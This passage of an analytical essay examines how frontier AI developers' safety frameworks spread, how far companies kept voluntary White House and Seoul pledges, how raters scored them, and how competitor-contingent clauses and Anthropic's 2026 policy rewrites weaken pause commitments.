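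Other developers weakened the promise to pause more than any other part of Anthropic's policy when they copied it. Anthropic presented a pause as automatic if safeguards were late. OpenAI's limits on development had a similar effect, but its framework called pausing a "last resort" and told the advisory group to recommend the least disruptive measures possible. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged DeepMind's first version weaker still. It complained that the framework "doesn't contain commitments" and expressed hope that the company had merely been rushing to publish before Seoul. By December 2025, a third of the frameworks had no condition for halting development.

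### Imitation, a shared template or a government request

Other developers might have copied Anthropic's policy, worked from METR's proposal as Anthropic had, or published policies because governments asked them to. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They don't give evidence for this, but some of the wording in those frameworks supports it.

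Anthropic's policy separates the risks of "merely possessing" a powerful model from the risks of its "active use". Three months later, OpenAI's framework separated containment measures, for risks related to "possession" of a model, from deployment measures, for risks from "active use". METR's September proposal also treats building and deploying a model as separate decisions, but doesn't use these terms.

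DeepMind may also have taken numbers from Anthropic's policy. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, the framework's first version had a sixfold safety buffer and testing every three months, both of which were in Anthropic's policy. Five months after DeepMind published, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. If DeepMind did copy the buffer, it borrowed a figure that Anthropic couldn't yet measure, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of imitation under uncertainty. But METR had also published sample wording for such policies, so both companies may have used a common draft.

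OpenAI's 2023 framework credits other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, but it links to METR's proposal, even though Anthropic was the company that had published a policy. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* says its approach draws on a proposal "first introduced by METR". These acknowledgements are weak evidence that OpenAI did not imitate Anthropic, because a company has an obvious reason to credit a non-profit instead of a competitor.

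METR had working relationships with both companies. Its staff had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and an earlier Claude model for Anthropic, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had written a paper with Christiano about testing models for extreme risks. Staff moves between organisations are harder to connect to any particular document. Holden Karnofsky, for example, helped METR word its proposal and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, but the other frameworks already existed by then.

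Before Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold and had reviewed GPT-4. The board didn't decide whether to train a model, so the Preparedness Framework's limits on development went beyond its role.

Government requests best explain the later frameworks. Anthropic's policy had been public for well over a year when Cohere published its own, and in the meantime Cohere had made a promise to governments with a deadline. METR notes that IBM and Samsung published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments, although it doesn't include them in its twelve. OpenAI's timing also fits a government request, since its *Frontier risk and preparedness* presented the company's plans as part of its contribution to the Bletchley summit.

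The British request wasn't independent of METR, however. METR wrote in its proposal that it had been consulting "several parties" about these policies, and the footnote points to Donelan, a California state senator and Anthropic. In October the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action". The government was therefore asking all the developers to do what METR had proposed and at least one had already done.

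OpenAI was probably responding to Anthropic and METR, on a timetable set by the summit. DeepMind's decision is the hardest to explain, because its framework resembles Anthropic's but came out four days before the Seoul summit. Most of the other nine probably wrote frameworks mainly because they had promised governments they would, and they had existing frameworks to copy.

Internal documents could settle much of this. If OpenAI had a draft from before 19 September 2023 with thresholds and a rule for halting development, it can't have got those ideas from Anthropic's published policy. The exact date of Donelan's request would show whether it came before the policy, and METR's drafts would show who had seen the sample wording. Comparing developers that signed the Seoul commitments with similar ones that didn't would also help. If the non-signatories published frameworks just as often, the commitments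 probably made little difference.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, which provides another test of whether other companies were following Anthropic or keeping a promise to governments. Companies that were following Anthropic would probably weaken their own commitments soon afterwards, while the others would have less reason to.

### Was it a race to the top?

When Anthropic announced its safety policy in 2023, it hoped for a "race to the top". A company with such a policy can't train more powerful models until it has solved the safety problems they raise. If every frontier developer had one, they would compete to solve those problems so that they could build better models.

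According to Anthropic's 2026 account, the policy was supposed to make safeguards a requirement for the company's own launches, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and perhaps shape industry standards and laws. If a model reached a danger threshold, Anthropic would also have evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The company didn't expect to manage safeguards for the most advanced models alone, so it hoped to coordinate them with governments.

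Anthropic thinks the first parts worked. It built better filters against chemical and biological weapons because level 3 required them, and some other companies have since introduced similar filters. The part about persuading others mostly failed. Anthropic's models came close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, so the public case was weak, and the federal government didn't act. Anthropic's assessment of its own influence deserves some suspicion, but it includes failures that a purely promotional account would have left out.

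Sceptics doubted from the start that the documents were worth copying. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a review of the replies to the British request, judged that none was "close to adequate", although some were much better than others. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes a critic who complained that people were confusing Anthropic's actual policy with METR's ideal one. The critic also objected that the name implies a company can scale responsibly and should keep scaling by default.

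The spread of frameworks is good evidence that developers adopt similar policies, but in a race to the top they would also raise their standards to match or beat one another. OpenAI's more frequent testing might be an example, but DeepMind then chose a longer interval between tests than either OpenAI or Anthropic. The small improvements between METR's two counts could also be a response to regulation, since European and Californian rules on frameworks arrived during the same period.

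Adopting a framework also had little commercial cost at first. Anthropic assured customers that its policy wouldn't alter current uses of Claude or disrupt its products. Its level 2 deployment measures overlapped substantially with promises that it and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. The expensive obligations would begin only with more dangerous models, so a rival could publish a similar policy without delaying launches or losing sales.

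Profit may help explain which elements spread furthest. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include security for model weights, which is expensive but protects a developer's most valuable property from competitors. Only eight include conditions for halting development. A halt would set a developer back against its rivals and bring in no revenue.

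## Whether companies keep their voluntary pledges

In July 2023, Anthropic and six other companies made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. The promises were supposed to hold until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether the sixteen companies had kept their pledges, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, based on the commitments' own wording, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled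 the rest.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The full version of the paper gives the average as 53%, while the conference proceedings give 54% and the proceedings' web page gives 52%. In the full version, the companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
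| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models before release to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

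Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. That count includes Palantir, a data analysis company, whose score is 0% in the paper's text but 100% in one of its charts. If the chart is right, ten companies scored zero and the average score is 23%.

### One indicator, worked through

The low scores for weight security are surprising because nearly all the frontier safety frameworks cover it. One indicator that helps explain the scores concerns the "robust insider threat detection program" that the companies promised the White House, meaning a way to catch employees who might steal a model or help someone else steal one.

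Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme among its level 2 security measures. They gave Adobe a zero because they found no relevant evidence, and Amazon a zero because they found nothing specific to Nova, its main model. OpenAI did not get the point either, one of only five it missed.

Anthropic got its point for stating, in a document that is itself a set of promises, that it had such a programme. That doesn't show that the programme is robust. Amazon's zero is even less informative. A company that runs so much of the world's cloud computing very probably watches for disloyal employees, and it has good security reasons not to publish how. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise, kept its practices secret, or described them on a page the researchers couldn't find. Only one of the eight commitments,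 the one on public reporting, included a promise to tell the public anything.

High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full points for marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the sixteen make models that produce either. The others, including Anthropic, got the points by default. Without the four indicators for marking audio and images, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, but Wang and colleagues add that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

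The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

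Commercial interest explains some of the pattern. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. But half of the companies scored zero on the commitment to publicize rewards for reporting flaws, even though they have an obvious reason to do so, since more people would then look for flaws.

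Loose wording made it easier for companies to keep their promises, or at least to claim they had. The July text covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company could argue that a weaker new model was exempt. Meta counted its public documents about its models as "information sharing". Wang and colleagues rejected this because they thought the promise meant sharing something that wasn't already public. They recommend that future commitments define what counts as success and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

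### Publishing a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it depends on whether a company has published a safety framework. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them: Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu in China. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing procedures without saying how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung, whose document covers AI that runs on its devices.

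At least two of the eight, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no full framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, recommends that both publish one.

Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework, which is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, but they may not have done so because they signed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions two developers that didn't sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and neither had a framework. However, both are Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories had published one either, so the companies' nationality would explain the difference just as well.

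Companies don't always follow the frameworks they publish. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. The model scored above the thresholds for cybersecurity tests in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the companies' commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

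### Rating the frameworks and the companies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" doing something. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

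None of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it wasn't already watching for, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A framework that copied the best answer any company had given on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that companies could do much better now. That is probably right, although a company the size of Magic may not be able to adopt a safeguard that suits OpenAI.

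Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational. It comes from a risk management framework proposed by SaferAI's Siméon Campos and others, so a developer that manages risk by a different method will lose marks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. They rated what the frameworks contain, not how well they work, so a company could earn marks for setting a danger threshold too high to catch anything. Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework in force before the company withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026.

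The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses AI companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence includes test results, safety incidents, whistleblowing policies, positions on legislation and survey responses from five of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

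Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

| Developer | White House commitments, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
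| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No framework | D− |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | No framework | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The institute's views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, a call to prohibit the development of AI far more capable than people, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. A careful company might have declined to do either. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but outsiders can't tell how much they affected the results because the experts' individual grades are confidential. The panel also includes people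 who campaign on these issues, such as Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode advocates AI regulation.

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three ratings, which is some evidence that the ratings measure something real. But the ratings aren't fully independent. The institute's section on frameworks uses the same four headings as SaferAI's, and companies that publish a lot tend to score better in all three. OpenAI scored 83% on the White House commitments and 33% with SaferAI because the two ratings had different standards. A company could score well on the White House commitments by showing that it had done something towards a vague promise, whereas SaferAI looked for precise promises about the future.

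Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no frameworks, did better overall than xAI, which has one. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also found that Chinese rules on labelling content and reporting incidents gave those firms a stronger baseline of accountability than their Western competitors on some indicators.

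### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

Companies in other industries made joint safety promises before AI developers did. According to Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, such codes appear in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association started a programme called Responsible Care and required its roughly 180 member companies to join. They had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets for cutting pollution and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules,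 but it never did.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the programme to test two theories. The first is that companies will behave better even without penalties, because of the pressures DiMaggio and Powell described: embarrassment in front of peers, shared professional values and the chance to copy what works. The second is that companies will join for the sake of their reputation and then do little. King and Lenox compared members with non-members and favoured the second theory. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

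Lenox put the finding more bluntly in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, Responsible Care members had improved their pollution control significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, after accounting for plant size and products.

This doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. Members did improve, and the companies with the worst records may have had the most to gain from membership, a problem economists call adverse selection. Either way, membership was a poor guide to a company's conduct. King and Lenox warn that a shared code can be a "smoke screen" that hides differences outsiders could have used to pressure the worst companies. A list of signatories to the White House or Seoul commitments could have the same effect, which is a good argument for publishing ratings, even imperfect ones.

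In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) writes that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Each company can therefore leave the effort of self-regulation to others, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

American nuclear operators faced the same temptation after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but the body they created, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had more power over its members. Teams that included engineers from other operators inspected and rated each plant, and a poor rating could embarrass a chief executive in front of the industry and raise the plant's insurance costs. INPO could also turn to the government. King and Lenox report that it twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

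It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most, but insurance probably wasn't enough by itself. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the nuclear industry already had insurance and direct regulation before Three Mile Island, and neither prevented the accident. Private nuclear insurers also offer only $500 million of cover, less than the insurance on a single commercial aircraft, and the government covers losses above that.

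INPO had another advantage that AI developers lack. Most American electricity companies were local monopolies at the time, so an operator could show its weaknesses to its peers without losing customers to them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to apply safety frameworks and runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share safety information, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details about how this works.

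The Forum falls between Responsible Care and INPO. Like INPO, it has a small group of members who understand one another's technology and could all suffer from one company's accident. But its powers are closer to those of Responsible Care. Membership is voluntary, and the Forum has no public system for rating or penalising members. It also has no regulator to which it could report a member that refused to cooperate.

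The Frontier Model Forum's six members scored highest on the White House commitments, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues counted membership as a way of sharing information, which earned members up to two of the 30 points and so explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap. Most of the rest probably reflects the kind of company that joins. The members are large developers with safety teams and a lot of published research, while the other ten include companies like Adobe and Salesforce, for which some of the commitments made little sense.

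### What antitrust law allows

The Forum's members couldn't simply agree to punish one another, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. King and Lenox give the same reason for the chemical association's weak enforcement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' motives. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

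This matters most for an agreement to pause development, which a court could see as competitors agreeing to limit output. Felstead considers four ways of organising a pause if tests show that a model is dangerous:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails the tests. This carries considerable risk.
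- Each company makes a separate agreement with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor finds a dangerous model at any of them. This is still risky, since one company's failed test would restrict another's output, but the auditor's independence would give the companies a better case for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it wouldn't violate antitrust law.

The best precedent for leniency is a case about American college football, in which the Supreme Court accepted that teams have to agree on some rules because without them there would be no game to sell. AI developers would find that harder to argue, since they can sell models without agreeing on anything.

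Good intentions wouldn't protect companies that agreed on prices. In Felstead's example, two developers promise not to undercut each other so that both can afford safety research, and a court could still treat this as price fixing. Other kinds of cooperation look legally safer, such as in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. But the US competition authorities' joint guidance on working with competitors lapsed in 2024, and state attorneys general and private companies can also sue. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what they would allow.

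Antitrust law therefore favours promises that a company makes alone, which are also the easiest for rivals to exploit. But it is a poor excuse for most of the failures described above, because Mistral was still free to publish a safety framework and xAI was still free to publish a system card.

### A self-regulator with legal powers

Thomas thinks Congress could solve both problems by copying an arrangement from finance. Stockbrokers in the United States must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the industry. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or ban them for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the rules and can change them. Because this system is based on a statute, more than 3,000 competing firms can follow common standards without breaking antitrust law.

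In Thomas's version, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would gain new powers as a self-regulator. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. The Forum could set minimum testing periods, for example, or require extra tests for any model that scored above a threshold on biological weapons. It could suspend and fine a developer that released such a model without completing the extra tests. Small rule changes could take effect immediately, which would help the rules keep up with the technology.

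This would work like the penalty on every company that undercuts in the two-company game, if it were large enough and the self-regulator could detect violations.

The main worry is that the companies would end up controlling their regulator. Thomas accepts that this risk is real but argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that formal rule-making would at least happen in public. He also thinks a dozen developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. That may be true, but FINRA can expel a small broker with little effect on anyone else. An AI regulator would need far more courage to suspend the main product of one of a dozen very powerful companies, each with a seat on its board.

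The proposal also has limited reach abroad, because Congress could regulate foreign companies only if they wanted to do business in the United States. Of the six companies that promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one by December 2025, only Inflection is American.

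## How pledges weaken when they depend on competitors

A company that makes a safety promise alone can lose business to rivals that haven't made it. Since late 2024, several frontier developers have responded by making promises that depend on what their competitors do. Most of these promises let a company do less if a rival does less, though a few require it to do more if rivals do more.

### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

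The second version of OpenAI's safety framework, summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), added an exception based on what rivals do. The first version, from December 2023, had none. The second version covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "high" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with "critical" capability, which could open up new routes, also needs safeguards during development.

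The exception applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

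*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the framework's full wording, which is a little different. A rival's model can trigger the exception even before release. But OpenAI can relax its safeguards only in the area where the rival was careless, so a rival's carelessness about cybersecurity wouldn't excuse weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI also promises to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

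These conditions were stricter than any comparable ones in other companies' frameworks at the time, but OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the company has met them. The wording also leaves room for much weaker safeguards. If a rival's filter blocked 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could lower its own filter's rate from 95% to 61% and still satisfy the fourth condition. Only the third condition could prevent this, and OpenAI hasn't defined a "meaningful" increase in risk.

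### Six companies that look at their rivals

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Measuring it is often sensible, because a model that only repeats what is in any library adds little danger. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, focus on a version that counts competitors' models as part of the existing risk. They found explicit or implicit comparisons with rivals in the safety frameworks of at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025.

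| Company | Comparison introduced | How rivals' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The September 2025 version drops this line but allows weaker security for a model no more capable than less secure public ones |
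| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe wouldn't happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weights models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards on the four conditions above |

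Anthropic and OpenAI would have to decide to lower a safeguard. Meta includes the comparison with rivals in its definition of danger, so a model might not count as critical because a rival had released a similar one. Meta would then have no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce, which makes the weakening harder for outsiders to notice.

Other industries rarely reason like this. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulation requires new systems to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, whereas AI developers are comparing themselves with the least careful company in the field.

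Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why their pledges depend on competitors. Anthropic wrote that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without protection, its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI similarly said that a rival's release would limit what its own safeguards could achieve. Safeguards take money and time, but none of the six frameworks mentions losing customers. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about losing them too. A company that wanted to save money could therefore give the same explanation for the same decision as a company that cared only about total risk.

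A company whose safety pledge depends on its competitors has to make two difficult judgements about them. The first is whether a rival's model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its level 3 safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A developer that can't settle this question for its own model will struggle to settle it for a competitor's. The second judgement is whether the rival's safeguards are weaker than the company's own, which is hard to tell because rivals keep some safeguards secret and tests of a finished model may not reveal them all. Competitive pressure could bias both judgements towards the answer that lets the company relax its pledge.

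The third judgement is that weaker safeguards won't add much to total risk. For deliberate misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely because models have different strengths.

The argument is even weaker for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. If a rival with 10 million users gives dangerous health advice to one user in 100,000, it endangers 100 people. If a company with 500 million users drops to the same standard, it endangers another 5,000. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping. A second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and the two might also help each other.

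A company that lowers a safeguard may also be taking a legal risk. It would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had once recognised the danger and protected people against it. Williams and colleagues add that some courts hold each of several contributors liable even when the harm would have happened without that contributor, as when a worker breathes asbestos at several mines.

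### How small increases add up

Even if companies made all these judgements perfectly, total risk could still climb. Suppose, for illustration, that developers accept any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and that every release adds exactly 5%. If risk starts at 100, the first release takes it to 105 and the second to 110.25. After 15 releases, or three from each of five developers, it has more than doubled, to about 208, though no company decided to double it. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum has also warned of "risk creep".

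Part of the growth comes from the moving baseline. If each release added 5% of the original risk instead, the total would rise from 100 to 175 after 15 releases. That is still a large increase, so limiting the total matters most. Under a rule that risk must never exceed 120, developers could make three of the compounding releases (115.8) but not the fourth (121.6). Real risks can't be measured this precisely, and safeguards sometimes improve between releases, but a developer doesn't need exact figures to ask how much it has already conceded.

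OpenAI's third condition would stop the drift if the company measured overall risk from a fixed date and counted every earlier adjustment. If it starts afresh each time, a 5% increase might pass as not "meaningful" every time. The fourth condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. If every developer had such a rule, safeguards couldn't fall below the weakest that already existed, though the rule wouldn't limit how many models companies released at that level. Confirming the facts first would slow OpenAI down a little, and acknowledging adjustments publicly would at least let outsiders count them.

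People may also stop noticing the increases. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets, though the design allowed for none. The shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to treat some damage as acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett and colleagues argue that AI launches without a catastrophe have the same effect on frontier developers.

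A clean record is limited evidence that releases are safe. If each release carried a 2% chance of disaster, there would still be an 82% chance of ten releases in a row without one.

It is hard to tell from outside when a pledge is weakening. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that its new policy would allow six months. Anthropic's reason was that the short interval had forced staff to rush, and better tests half as often could well be safer. But from outside, the change looks like a company breaking a rule and then relaxing it to fit.

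The disaster analogies don't help much with such cases. NASA had an engineering specification and could see the damaged seals, whereas AI developers have no agreed standard to deviate from, so some of their changes to pledges are bound to reflect learning. Disasters are also a biased sample, because investigators trace them back to relaxed rules but seldom study organisations that relaxed a rule and turned out to be right. At both NASA and Boeing, the danger built up mainly within the organisation and its suppliers, so we can't learn much from either disaster about how competitor-contingent clauses could spread the same tolerance from one company to another.

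### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits both that wording and the pause commitment.

The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists are similar for dangers that already exist. If a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain its level 3 protections, which it expects to meet its recommendation for the industry.

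The lists diverge for more powerful models. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even attackers backed by a major state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans at that point to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its important development work, and test its models' behaviour. It says it can't guarantee more by itself. Williams and Freund, also of GovAI, point out that the earlier policy presented security roughly as strong as Level 4 as something Anthropic would do alone. They also stress that the company didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

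In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. The report must cover Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. When the industry's overall risk is high, Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The approval requirement is a better check than OpenAI's conditions in one respect, because management can't approve its own argument.

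The April 2026 version gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. In the July version, Anthropic narrowed access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't promise to meet. One was to get better at bypassing its own chemical and biological weapons filters than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, though nobody outside the company had to agree that it had.

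### Three promises about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix that says what the company will do in three situations that depend on its rivals. The table is based on the policy.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer has a significant lead |
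| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

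"Highly capable" is a very high bar. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is a plausible cause. Only the third promise can apply to models below that level.

Even above it, the promises leave out the most worrying case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to reach this level at the same time, and one rival is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every competitor has strong safety measures, so nothing in the table requires Anthropic to delay, which is the same trap as in the two-company payoff table.

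The word "every" makes the second promise fragile. If each of three rivals is independently 80% likely to be careful, the chance that all three are is only 51%. The first promise lasts only as long as the company's lead. A company with a six-month lead that needs nine months to finish a safeguard would lose its lead, and therefore its obligation, before the safeguard was ready.

Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether a situation applies, so the default matters. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. This means that when nobody can tell how careful the rivals are, the policy now favours carrying on, where it used to favour caution.

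### Did Anthropic break its promise?

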